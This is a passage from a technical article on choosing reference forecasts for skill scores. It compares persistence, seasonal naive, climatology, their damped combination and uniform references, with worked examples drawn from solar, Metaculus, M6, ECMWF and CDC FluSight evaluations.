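| 2 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.535 |
| 20 | 0.563 |

Adding older values to a persistence ensemble increases its spread but moves the forecast away from the current state. With 20 values the ensemble is no better than climatology, which scores 0.564. A larger ensemble does better when yesterday's value is hardly more informative than one from three weeks ago, as may be the case for cloud cover, so no single size is best everywhere.

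Skill scores from different papers are hard to compare when the papers choose different references. *Benchmark Probabilistic Solar Forecasts* (2020) found wide variation in the references that solar studies used, and compared ten variants from six classes. *A universal benchmarking method for probabilistic solar irradiance* (2019) proposes a reference that uses the entire history, sorted by time of day. The reference's score depends only on the place and the time resolution, so two researchers with the same data should get nearly the same number. Although it is called a "complete-history persistence ensemble", it is a climatology, because it gives the latest day no more weight than any other.

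*A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts* (Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret, 2021) lists the properties required of a climatological reference. One is that the reference must not depend on choices such as the number of past measurements or the forecast horizon, which excludes the persistence ensemble. Any form of persistence would fail this requirement, because its score has to get worse as the horizon grows. But if a reference had the same score at one hour as at one day, an hour-ahead forecast would show skill just because the forecaster knows that it is cloudy now.

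Isotonic regression, used above to recalibrate forecasts, can also turn a single-value forecast into a distribution when fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, recommend it for building reference forecasts because it has no parameters to tune. The single-value forecast can be a persistence forecast or the irradiance expected under a cloudless sky.

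Gneiting and colleagues used this conversion to compare AI weather models, and they also applied it to persistence in an older data set. In their simulation with a skewed outcome, the true median had a mean absolute error of 5.00, and the distributions built from it had a mean CRPS of 3.52, again about 30% lower. Starting from the true mean or the true 90% quantile also gave 3.52, because the method uses only the order of the single-valued forecasts. With real forecasts, the converted version of ECMWF's single high-resolution run scored almost the same as ECMWF's actual ensemble, so the conversion gives a realistic amount of spread.

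Biegert and colleagues risk overfitting because they fit the method separately for every grid point, variable and lead time, each time on the 702 forecasts that they then score. Gneiting and colleagues call scores obtained this way slightly optimistic. This matters little when every model gets the same treatment, but a reference for live forecasts, like a climatology, should be fitted only to earlier data.

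### Seasonal naive

Plain persistence forecasts poorly when a regular cycle changes the series substantially within the forecast horizon. A bakery's Friday sales are a poor guide to Saturday's, as is solar output at 8 am to output at noon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Benchmark Forecasts*, the documentation of a US platform for comparing solar forecasts, describes how the platform can use last Sunday's net load as the forecast for next Sunday. Net load is electricity demand minus the output of customers' own solar panels.

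Seasonal naive should replace persistence when the outcome correlates more strongly with the value one cycle earlier than with the latest value. Suppose the bakery sells about 90 loaves on weekdays and 150 on Saturdays, and daily sales vary independently around those levels with a standard deviation of 20 loaves. On Friday evening, persistence puts the centre of Saturday's forecast about 60 loaves too low. Seasonal naive has no such bias, and its error has a standard deviation of √2 × 20, or about 28 loaves, because both Saturdays vary.

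The forecast's spread has to come from past differences between values one week apart, such as each Saturday minus the Saturday before. The spread is the same for every horizon up to one week, because the copied value is always exactly a week older than the outcome. For horizons of eight to fourteen days, the forecast has to copy a value two weeks older than the outcome, so the spread should come from two-week differences.

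With the right spread, seasonal naive has an expected CRPS of 16.0 loaves in this example. A climatology for each weekday gets 11.3, since it doesn't copy the random part of one Saturday's sales. Averaging the last four Saturdays gets 12.6. If the bakery were growing quickly, the latest Saturday alone could give a better forecast, so seasonal naive suits series whose level drifts. For daily temperature, last year's value on the same date is little more than one random draw from climatology, so seasonal naive scores about 41% worse than climatology.

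Another remedy is to remove the cycle first and persist what remains. If today is 3 °C warmer than normal for the date, the forecast for next week is 3 °C above next week's normal. Solar forecasters do this with a ratio called the clear-sky index, which is the measured irradiance divided by the irradiance that a model gives for a cloudless sky. If the index is 0.6 at 8 am, the forecast for noon is 60% of the model's cloudless-sky irradiance at noon. *Benchmarks for solar radiation time series forecasting* tests five naive methods that need no training and concludes that the right choice depends on features of the series such as its seasonality.

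### Where climatology overtakes persistence

In the artificial series, persistence with the right normal spread has an expected CRPS of √(2(1 − ρ)/π), where ρ is the correlation between the latest value and the outcome. Climatology's expected CRPS is 1/√π, or 0.564, at every horizon. The two are equal when ρ = 0.5, and persistence is the stronger reference only when ρ is higher.

The best forecast is the distribution of the outcome given the latest value x. For normal variables, this distribution has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ², so its expected CRPS is √((1 − ρ²)/π).

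| Steps ahead | Correlation with the latest value | Persistence, no spread | Persistence, right spread | Climatology | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.505 | 0.357 | 0.564 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.677 | 0.479 | 0.564 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.788 | 0.557 | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.867 | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.066 | 0.754 | 0.564 | 0.561 |

Climatology starts to score better than persistence between three and four steps ahead. If persistence is a single value with no spread, this happens between one and two steps ahead, because the single value needs a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome to match climatology. At ten steps, persistence with the right spread scores 34% worse than climatology, so a forecaster who ignores the current state could still get a good skill score against it.

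The correlations must be between departures from normal. A yearly cycle raises the correlation between two days a month apart, since the days tend to be both warm or both cold, but climatology already includes the cycle. Counting it in the correlation would put the crossing point too late.

Persistence is worse than the best forecast even where it beats climatology, because it centers on the latest value even though unusual values tend to be followed by values closer to the mean. Suppose the latest value is 1.5, well above the mean. One step later, the outcome has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, so it falls below persistence's median of 1.5 about 69% of the time. After a value equally far below the mean, the outcome falls below persistence's median only 31% of the time. These errors cancel, so persistence with the right spread is calibrated overall but not conditional on the latest value.

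### Combining the two references

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, says most meteorologists accepted that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. A weighted combination of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so neither meets that standard. Murphy notes that researchers had known this for about 30 years, with little effect on practice. He expected that using the combination as the reference would lower the skill scores of many kinds of operational weather forecast.

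The weight follows from the error variance. Let the reference forecast k times the latest value, measured from the mean. With k = 1 this is persistence, and with k = 0 it is the climatological mean. The error variance is

1 + k² − 2kρ,

which is lowest at k = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². The best weight on persistence is therefore its correlation with the outcome, and the remaining weight goes to climatology. For the artificial series this combination, with the right spread, is the best forecast in the table.

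Meteorologists call this kind of forecast damped persistence. The seasonal climate forecasts that Barnston describes use it for sea surface temperatures outside the tropics. In these forecasts, last month's departure from normal decays with an e-folding time of three months, so 72% of it remains after one month, 37% after three and 14% after six.

For quantile forecasts, the evaluator can average the persistence and climatology quantiles at each level, with weight ρ, the autocorrelation, on persistence. The averaged forecast has the right centre, but its spread is too wide, by 18% when ρ is 0.8 and 15% when it is 0.5. The extra width raises the expected CRPS by less than 1%. Isotonic regression on the latest value also damps the forecast toward the mean, because with enough data it estimates the distribution of outcomes that followed each value, wherever that distribution is centred.

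Murphy's argument is strongest where persistence and climatology are about equally good. At a correlation of 0.5, the combination's expected CRPS is 13% lower than that of either, so a forecaster who knew only the weather's average and day-to-day correlation would get a skill score of 0.13 against either of these usual references. The combination's advantage over the better of the two shrinks to 5% at a correlation of 0.8 and 2% at 0.2.

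The main objections to the combination are that it is harder to explain than persistence and harder to compare across studies. Persistence needs no explanation, and a health official can easily judge what it means to beat last week's number. A combination needs a weight for every horizon, which different researchers may estimate from different years. It is also unclear how much fitting a reference forecast should allow. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined persistence, the recent monthly trend and climatology, choosing among predictors by regression. They regard the result as the optimal "no-skill" forecast because they deliberately left out anything based on physics, but others could reasonably call it a statistical model.

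Small errors in estimating the weight k have little effect. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the error variance, which raises the expected CRPS by 1.4% when ρ is 0.8 and 0.7% when it is 0.5. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020) strongly recommends the combination. *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland, 2022) tested it on the clear-sky index at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda region of South America, using data from 2019 and 2020, and found that changing the year used to estimate the weights made only a slight difference.

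Their comparison also included a regression on the five latest measurements, to see how much a slightly more complex method could improve the forecasts. For hourly forecasts, the combination had by far the lowest root mean squared error of the simple references at every horizon and almost matched the regression. But on absolute error, plain persistence of the clear-sky index was competitive up to about three hours ahead. For ten-minute forecasts, the best reference on absolute error was an average of recent values, using more values at longer horizons.

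The usual weights for the combined reference minimise squared error, so the combination estimates the mean. The quantile score at the median is half the absolute error, so the median minimises its expected value. The mean and median can differ because the clear-sky index is often skewed, with clear hours clustering near 1. Evaluators who score quantiles should therefore fit the combination to quantile scores, by quantile regression on the latest value or by isotonic regression. Otherwise it may be a weaker reference at some quantile levels than the forecasts it combines.

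Alonso-Suárez and colleagues still favour the combination as a common baseline, though they acknowledge the trade-off between a better reference and one that everybody uses. The size of the forecaster's gain can help decide whether the combination is needed. If the forecaster scores 30% lower than both persistence and climatology, the combination is unlikely to overturn the result, because under the assumptions above it can be at most 13% better than the better of the two. If the margin is 10%, the forecaster may have learned nothing beyond the correlation, and the evaluator should compute the combination before claiming skill. Publishing the score of plain persistence as well takes almost no extra work and keeps the results comparable with older ones.

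The combination also requires a stable average to return to. In the first year of COVID-19, there were no past seasons from which to build a climatology, and death counts had no normal level. Persistence with a spread was almost the only naive reference available. It was harder to beat at short range. Eleven models scored better than the Hub's baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead.

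## The uniform distribution as the reference

Some questions have neither a record of past outcomes nor a latest value. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the example of a new virus, where researchers want to know how long infection and the immunity after it last, but there are no official data yet. An evaluator can still make a reference forecast by setting a range of possible answers and spreading the probability evenly over it.

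A uniform forecast from a to b, with width L = b − a, has density 1/L inside the range and zero outside. Its quantile at level τ is a + τL. For the town whose high has mean 18 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, a range from 9 to 27 °C gives 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of 10.8, 13.5, 18.0, 22.5 and 25.2 °C. On the scale where the outcome has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this range runs from −3 to 3, so L is 6.

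### How the range sets the score

The cumulative distribution function of a uniform forecast is a straight line from 0 at a to 1 at b. For an outcome y inside the range, integrating the squared gaps on each side of y gives

CRPS = ((y − a)³ + (b − y)³) / (3L²).

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give an equivalent formula. With the range centred on 0, it becomes

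CRPS = L/12 + y²/L.

The score is L/12 if the outcome lands in the middle of the range and L/3 if it lands at either end. If it lands outside the range, the score is L/3 plus the distance to the nearer end.

For a standard normal outcome, y² averages 1, so the expected CRPS is L/12 + 1/L, apart from a small correction for outcomes outside the range. The table shows how the width L changes the skill scores of two forecasters from earlier examples, climatology (CRPS 0.564) and the ideal forecaster (CRPS 0.399).

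| Width of the range | Expected CRPS of the uniform | Skill score of climatology | Skill score of the ideal forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | 0.570 | 1% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.667 | 15% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.933 | 40% | 57% |
| 20 | 1.717 | 67% | 77% |

Climatology has 15% skill on the narrower range and 40% on the wider one, although its forecasts are the same. The ideal forecaster also has 40% skill, but on the narrower range. Widening the range brings forecasters' skill scores closer together, because their quantile scores all become small relative to the reference's.

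The first row shows a uniform distribution with the same standard deviation as the outcome. Although about 8% of outcomes fall outside its range, its score is only 1% worse than that of the true distribution. The flat shape therefore barely worsens the score, and the wider references score worse almost entirely because of their width. But an organiser who could choose the width 3.46 would already know how much the outcome varies, and could issue climatology instead.

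The uniform's expected score also depends on the position of its range, and rises by m²/L if the centre is m away from the outcome's mean, where L is the width. For an outcome with a standard deviation of 1 and a range of width 10, moving the centre 2 standard deviations from the mean raises the uniform's expected score from 0.933 to 1.333, and climatology's skill score against it from 40% to 58%.

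### Uniform in which quantity

A uniform forecast stays uniform when converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the conversion only shifts and stretches the scale, but not when converted to logarithms. Suppose forecasters must predict how many people a new disease will infect in its first year, with a range from 1 to 10,000. An organiser could spread the probability evenly over the number of cases or over its logarithm.

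| | Uniform in cases | Uniform in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 1,001 | 2.5 |
| Median | 5,000 | 100 |
| 90% quantile | 9,000 | 3,981 |
| CRPS if 100 cases occur | 3,235 | 214 |
| CRPS if 5,000 cases occur | 833 | 3,397 |

Both references spread probability evenly over the range, each on its own scale, but the chance of fewer than 100 cases is 1% under the first and 50% under the second. If 100 cases occur, a score of 150 is 95% better than the first reference's score and 30% better than the second's. "No knowledge" therefore doesn't define a single forecast, and the organiser has to choose a scale as well as a range.

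### Reasons for and against using it

A uniform reference needs no data, and anyone who knows the range can recompute it. This is useful on a platform that asks about elections, epidemics and company results, since no single method for computing climatology or persistence would cover them all. Metaculus, where thousands of people forecast such questions, calls its reference an "impartial baseline". Scoring worse than the reference over many questions is also a warning sign, because the forecaster would have done better by submitting the uniform distribution each time.

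The uniform is too easy to beat on a wide range, which is the usual complaint about it, but the range may also reflect a forecast by the person who set it. One question in a tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Suppose the answer is 400,000 and a forecaster's CRPS is 30,000 vehicles. If the question's author has looked up past deliveries and set a range from 200,000 to 600,000, the uniform scores about 33,000 and the forecaster's skill is 10%. With a range from 0 to 10 million, the uniform scores about 2.9 million and the same forecast has 99% skill. The narrow range already builds most of what the author knew into the reference, so the forecaster gets credit for knowing roughly how many cars Tesla sells only when the range is wide.

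A uniform reference is easiest to justify when the bounds follow from the quantity itself, as with a percentage that must lie between 0 and 100. Even then, it is a poor reference for a percentage that everyone expects to be below 5.

### Metaculus's baseline score

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a baseline score that compares each forecast with one that gives equal probability to all outcomes. The reference is 50% for a yes-or-no question, 1/N for each option of a question with N options, and a flat distribution for a numeric question. The score is positive if the forecast beats the reference. If the outcome falls outside a numeric question's range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to that side, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

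The baseline score uses the logarithmic score, not the CRPS. The worst score on a numeric question is −230, which a forecast receives when its density at the outcome is one hundredth of the uniform density. This implies that the score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the forecast density divided by the uniform density. Doubling a question's range halves the uniform density, which adds about 35 points to the score of an unchanged forecast. The median score on numeric questions was +14 as of November 2023, so the question writer's choice of range can matter more than a typical forecaster's margin over the reference. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, forecasting that distribution would earn an average of about 19 points on a range of width 6 and 44 on a range of width 10.

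Metaculus also publishes a peer score, the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and those of the others on the same question. The question's range affects every forecaster's density equally, so it cancels out of the difference. Metaculus relied mainly on peer and head-to-head scores to analyse the 2026 tournament, in which 173 AI forecasting programs answered 297 questions.

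In a separate analysis, Metaculus used the CRPS with a uniform reference on 88 numeric questions about AI, rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1. The uniform scored 0.172, and the platform's combined forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, scored 0.096, a skill score of 44%. The uniform would have scored 1/6, or 0.167, if the outcomes had been scattered evenly over the ranges. So on average the question authors had not centred their ranges closely on the outcomes, and a forecaster needed some knowledge beyond the range to beat the uniform.

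The same analysis concluded that forecasters did better on numeric questions than on yes-or-no ones, where the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. The comparison relies on the CRPS on a 0-to-1 range being the average of the Brier scores for all thresholds in the range. But thresholds near the ends of a wide range are easy to forecast. Doubling the width of every range around the same outcomes would have halved the forecasters' CRPS to about 0.048 without any improvement in their forecasts. The 44% is good evidence that the forecasts beat a flat guess, but it does not show that forecasters were more skilled on numeric questions.

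### Cooke's background measure

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining experts' opinions, uses the uniform distribution to measure sharpness. Experts give quantiles, usually at 5%, 50% and 95%, for the quantities of interest and for test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The model turns each expert's quantiles into a distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each interval, which requires a lower and an upper limit for the outermost intervals.

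Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the method sets these limits. The range starts at the lowest 5% quantile that any expert gave and ends at the highest 95% quantile, stretched if necessary to include the known answer. The analyst then extends it on both sides, usually by 10% of its width. An expert's information score is

the sum over the four intervals of f × ln(f/r),

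where f is the probability that the expert gave the interval (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and r is the share of the range that the interval takes up. It is zero for an expert whose distribution is uniform and grows as the quantiles move closer together.

Unlike a skill score, the information score is never negative, and the outcome affects it only by stretching the range. A confident expert who is always wrong therefore gets a high information score. A separate calibration score penalises such experts, and the model multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight.

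De Nooy gives an example with three experts and a true answer of 30, for which the standard range runs from 6 to 54. The table shows the experts' information scores on that range and on a wider one from −30 to 90.

| Expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Information score, range 6 to 54 | Information score, range −30 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 36, 50 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 20, 35, 45 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| 27, 31, 36 | 1.21 | 2.02 |

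Nane and Cooke call information scores "quite insensitive" to the size of the range. The differences between these experts' scores change by only 0.13 at most, but the ratios change far more. The third expert's score is 20 times the first's on the standard range and less than 3 times on the wide one. Ratios matter because the model multiplies information scores by calibration scores to set the weights. This change should rarely decide a real panel's weights, because the information score is an average over many questions and calibration scores usually differ by much larger factors. Still, one expert with a very high 95% quantile widens the range for all the others and makes them look more informative.

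The method also requires a choice of scale. Hanea and Nane advise using a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale when the experts' answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude.

### Five equal bins in the M6 competition

When forecasters give probabilities for bins, the uniform reference gives every bin the same probability. How hard it is to beat depends on how the organisers chose the bins. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long contest on 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the bottom fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on.

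The organisers used the ranked probability score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast and actual cumulative probabilities and here divides by five. The uniform reference gives each fifth a 20% probability, so it scores 0.24 for an asset that ends in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 for the second or fourth, and 0.08 for the middle. Because 20 assets land in each fifth every month, its monthly average is always 0.16.

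Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23%) beat the uniform forecast's score of 0.16 over the year, and three beat it in all twelve months. The median team scored 0.162 and the average team 0.179. Excluding the 25 teams that submitted the uniform forecast itself, 28% beat it. The uniform forecast was hard to beat partly because the teams were overconfident. Even among the 38 that did better, outcomes given a probability above about 30% happened less often than forecast.

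Although the uniform forecast was hard to beat, it did not use all the available knowledge. *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting and its application* (2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, argues that the reference was not really "following the market" and that there were simple ways to outperform it. A volatile share often ends in the top or bottom fifth, while a steady fund usually ends near the middle. Suppose half the assets are volatile and have chances of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% for the five bins, and the other half are steady and have chances of 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%. Across all assets, each bin still has a 20% chance, but a forecaster who gives each type its own chances scores 0.155, which is 3% better than the uniform forecast, without predicting which assets will rise.

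In M6, equal probabilities are the climatology of the whole pool of assets, not of each asset. A forecaster can therefore show skill by knowing only which assets are volatile. Pooling the two weather stations into one climatology has the same effect.

### When the uniform forecast is climatology

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition for AI forecasts three to four weeks ahead, also uses five bins, but it sets their boundaries from each place's own past. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the boundaries for weekly temperature, pressure and rainfall are the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% quantiles of 100 past values, so each bin holds a fifth of them. The values come from 20 years of data, with five dates from each year, all within four days of the target date. A forecast of 20% for every bin is therefore both uniform over the bins and climatological, and it gets a skill score of zero.

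This forecast isn't uniform in degrees. Its density is highest around the usual temperatures, because the middle bin is narrow and the outer ones are wide. The historical quantiles replace the arbitrary range that the uniform reference needed. Like any climatology, the forecast can go out of date. If a place warms by 0.3 °C over a decade and its weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the share of weeks in the top bin rises from 20% to about 30%.

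The two forecasts differ again when the categories are not equally common. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* also asks for the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical weather that moves slowly eastward. Its phases don't occur equally often, so ECMWF uses their historical frequencies as the reference. Rainfall causes a similar problem in dry places, where several of the category boundaries can be 0 mm. ECMWF leaves out areas where even the wettest fifth of weeks had no rain.

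### The same choice for yes-or-no questions

For a yes-or-no question, the uniform forecast is 50% and always has a Brier score of 0.25. Climatology is the base rate, the share of similar questions that resolved yes. If that share is r, forecasting r for every question gives an average score of r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is one half and lower otherwise. If 30% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus analysis had resolved yes, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the platform's 0.207.

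Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, chose the base rate for this reason. They gave language models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but no access to news or market prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the base rate scored 0.216, which corresponds to about 32% or 68% of them resolving yes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
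|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models released in 2025 | 0.183 to 0.192 | 23% to 27% | 11% to 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 6% | −8% |

The smallest model beats a coin flip but scores worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. The larger Qwen model's 3% lead could be due to chance. Li and colleagues computed the base rate from the same questions they scored, but with over a thousand questions this makes almost no difference, provided that a forecaster could have estimated the rate from earlier markets.

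## How the choice of reference changes the verdict

Two evaluators can score the same forecasts on the same outcomes and disagree about whether the forecasters showed any skill if they use different references. *Mind the Baseline* analyzes COVID-19 and influenza forecasts collected by public hubs, comparing the forecasting models with ten references in turn. For influenza, between 10% and 93% of the models beat the reference, depending on which one was used.

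*Baselines_Application_Data* (Stapper, 2025) contains the paper's code and data. *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, a software package by Stapper and Funk, also offers ten reference models, probably the same ones. They fall into five groups.

| What the reference uses | Models in the package |
|---|---|
| The latest value | Constant |
| The distribution of past values, whatever the date | Marginal, kernel density |
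| Values from similar dates in earlier seasons | Similar dates |
| A trend | Polynomial regression, increase–decrease–stable |
| Several past values, with estimated weights | ARMA, INARCH, exponential smoothing, STL |

The first three groups are forms of persistence and climatology. The last group contains statistical models that a team might well submit as its own forecast, so beating one is a bigger achievement. The package also has several ways of adding a spread, such as resampling past errors or assuming a normal distribution, and each gives a different reference and score.

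*Mind the Baseline* sets out criteria for a suitable reference, and none of the ten references met them all. One difficulty is that a well-calibrated reference did not necessarily forecast well. The long-run distribution, for example, is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about the current state. Conversely, few models beat the CDC's reference in the 2021–22 influenza season, even though its 95% intervals contained only 83% of outcomes.

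### Five seasons of one reference

FluSight uses the persistence reference, centred on last week's hospital admissions. Mathis and colleagues found that 6 of 23 models beat it in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 in 2022–23. Both totals include the reference itself and the FluSight ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile level. Without these two, 5 of the teams' 21 models beat the reference in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second.

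Eleven models, counting the ensemble, qualified in both seasons, and every one had a lower (better) relative WIS in the second. The evidence suggests that the reference explains at least part of this drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the teams improved. The table gives seven of the models. A relative WIS of 1 means that a model did as well as the reference.

| Model | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 |
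|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| SigSci-TSENS | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 | 0.83 |

The first season was mild and unusually long. In the second, national admissions surged in the autumn and then fell to 3,000 a week by the end of January. Persistence does badly when a series moves that fast in either direction. Some of the gain may be real, because the teams had more data from the new reporting system. The published scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Raw scores are no better a guide, since CMU-TimeSeries's WIS rose from 12.5 to 44.5 while its relative score improved.

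CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the reference beat only nine of 28 contributed models that season. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that 12 of 39 models, including the ensemble, beat the reference in every jurisdiction, which is a stricter test than beating it on average. In 2022–23, only the ensemble matched or beat the reference everywhere.

These figures are not a record of progress, even though the reference was built the same way each season, because the scale of the scores changed. By 2023–24 the CDC scored the logarithms of the counts, whereas the main results for the two earlier seasons used the counts. Changing the scale can matter as much as changing the reference. In 2022–23 one mechanistic model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the counts, the worst of any model that season. On the logarithms its relative WIS was 0.82, clearly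 better than the reference.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons, during which both the forecast target and the score changed. Up to 2019–20, teams forecast the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, and the review grades those forecasts with a version of the logarithmic score. For hospital admissions, from 2021–22, it uses relative WIS on the logarithmic scale. No type of model was consistently best, and the CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to forecast better, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. These findings compare models with each other within a season, so a change of score affects them much less than it affects the share of models that beat persistence.

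### How little the reference has to change

The 2021–22 results show why that share is so unstable. Five models had relative scores between 1.02 and 1.08, so all five would have beaten a slightly weaker reference. The next table counts the models that would have beaten the reference if its score had been better or worse by the same percentage on every forecast. The count includes the ensemble but not the reference.

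| Reference's score | Models beating it, 2021–22 (of 22) | Models beating it, 2022–23 (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% better | 1 | 4 |
| 10% better | 4 | 10 |
| As it was | 6 | 12 |
| 10% worse | 11 | 14 |
| 25% worse | 12 | 15 |

Changes of this size are realistic. Combining persistence with climatology can improve the score by up to 13%, as shown earlier, and using last week's count without a spread would have made the CDC reference's score 42% worse in 2021–22 and 18% worse in 2022–23. With that change, 16 of 22 models would have beaten the reference in the first season and 15 of 17 in the second. The success rate for the first season could therefore have been reported as 27% or 73%, depending only on whether the reference included a spread.

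The number of models that beat the reference also doesn't show how widely each one beat it. In 2022–23, VTSanghani-ExogModel narrowly beat the reference overall, with a relative WIS of 0.98, but beat it in only 35% of jurisdictions. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint was worse than the reference overall, at 1.05, but better in 80% of jurisdictions. The first model is preferable if the aim is to reduce total error, and the second if the aim is to improve forecasts in as many jurisdictions as possible. I would not rely on either measure without the other, and both are more informative than a count of the 12 models that beat the baseline.

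### When the ranking changes too

*Mind the Baseline* also found that some references produced substantially different rankings of the models. The choice of reference cannot change the ranking if each model's overall mean score is divided by the reference's, but it can if the ratios are calculated for each place and then averaged. Suppose models A and B forecast for two states, and the evaluator can use either P or Q as the reference.

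| | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Average ratio to P | Average ratio to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 10 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Reference P | 10 | 20 | 1 | |
| Reference Q | 20 | 16 | | 1 |

Model A ranks ahead of model B when the reference is P, and B ranks ahead of A when the reference is Q. Dividing a model's score in each state by the reference's score there gives that state a weight of one over the reference's score. Using P therefore gives state 1 twice the weight of state 2, and using Q gives state 2 slightly more weight than state 1. Two other summaries rank the models the same way whichever reference is used. The ratio of total scores puts B ahead, and the geometric mean of the ratios puts A ahead. These rankings differ because the two summaries weight the states differently.

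Such reversals could occur in the FluSight data. In 2021–22 the relative WIS of individual models in individual states ranged from 0.46 to 12.58, and a single value as high as 12.58 can dominate an ordinary average. The CDC found in 2023–24 that populous places such as Texas and California tended to have lower relative scores than less populous ones such as Alaska and Puerto Rico.

The choice of reference can also affect a ranking when forecasts are missing. CDC included any model that had submitted at least 75% of the forecasts, so the ranked models may not cover the same weeks and places, and a relative score's adjustment for those gaps depends on the reference. If every model submits every forecast, they can be ranked without a reference. Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first in the 2025–26 evaluation. A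 first place like that is much less sensitive to the choice of reference than the statement that 12 models beat persistence everywhere.

### Skill at different horizons

The choice of reference can determine whether skill appears to grow or shrink as forecasts reach further ahead. In the artificial series from the section on persistence, each value is 0.8 times the last one plus noise. Suppose a forecaster of this series who has extra information has an expected CRPS of 0.30 one step ahead and 0.46 four steps ahead.

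| Reference | Skill one step ahead | Skill four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 47% | 18% |
| Persistence, no spread | 41% | 47% |
| Persistence, right spread | 16% | 25% |
| Best combination of the two | 12% | 11% |

As the horizon lengthens, the forecaster's skill falls sharply against climatology, rises against persistence, and hardly changes against the combination. The forecasts are the same in every row, but the quality of each reference changes with the horizon. Only the last row comes close to measuring the value of the forecaster's extra information.

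Manokhin (2026) reports the same kind of switch in real series. One step ahead, simple references with a spread taken from their past errors did well. On the six datasets used to introduce DeepNPTS, a trained neural forecaster, their 95% intervals contained 84–85% of outcomes, against 66% for the neural model. Over longer horizons with a seasonal cycle, the random-walk reference became the weakest method and a pool of values from past seasons became the strongest. Using only the random walk as the reference would have substantially overstated the skill of other methods at those horizons.

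The appropriate reference depends on the subject as well as the horizon. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, uses the same persistence reference as FluSight but notes that distributions of past cases have consistently been a competitive benchmark for this disease. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* reviews a forecasting challenge on American lakes and rivers. The reference there is a climatology, a normal distribution for each site and day of the year with the mean and standard deviation of past values. The organisers chose it after looking at how the variables behave, which is sensible for a variable like water temperature that depends strongly on the time of year.

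A model can beat the right reference for its horizon and still get the peak wrong. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* reports that most models beat simple benchmarks, and that most of the differences from persistence were statistically significant once the evaluation included separate age groups. But many of the same models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early, in late January instead of mid-February for severe infections. A persistence forecast is completely flat, so a model can beat it by bending a little in the right direction.

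### Seasonal naive and the general forecasting models

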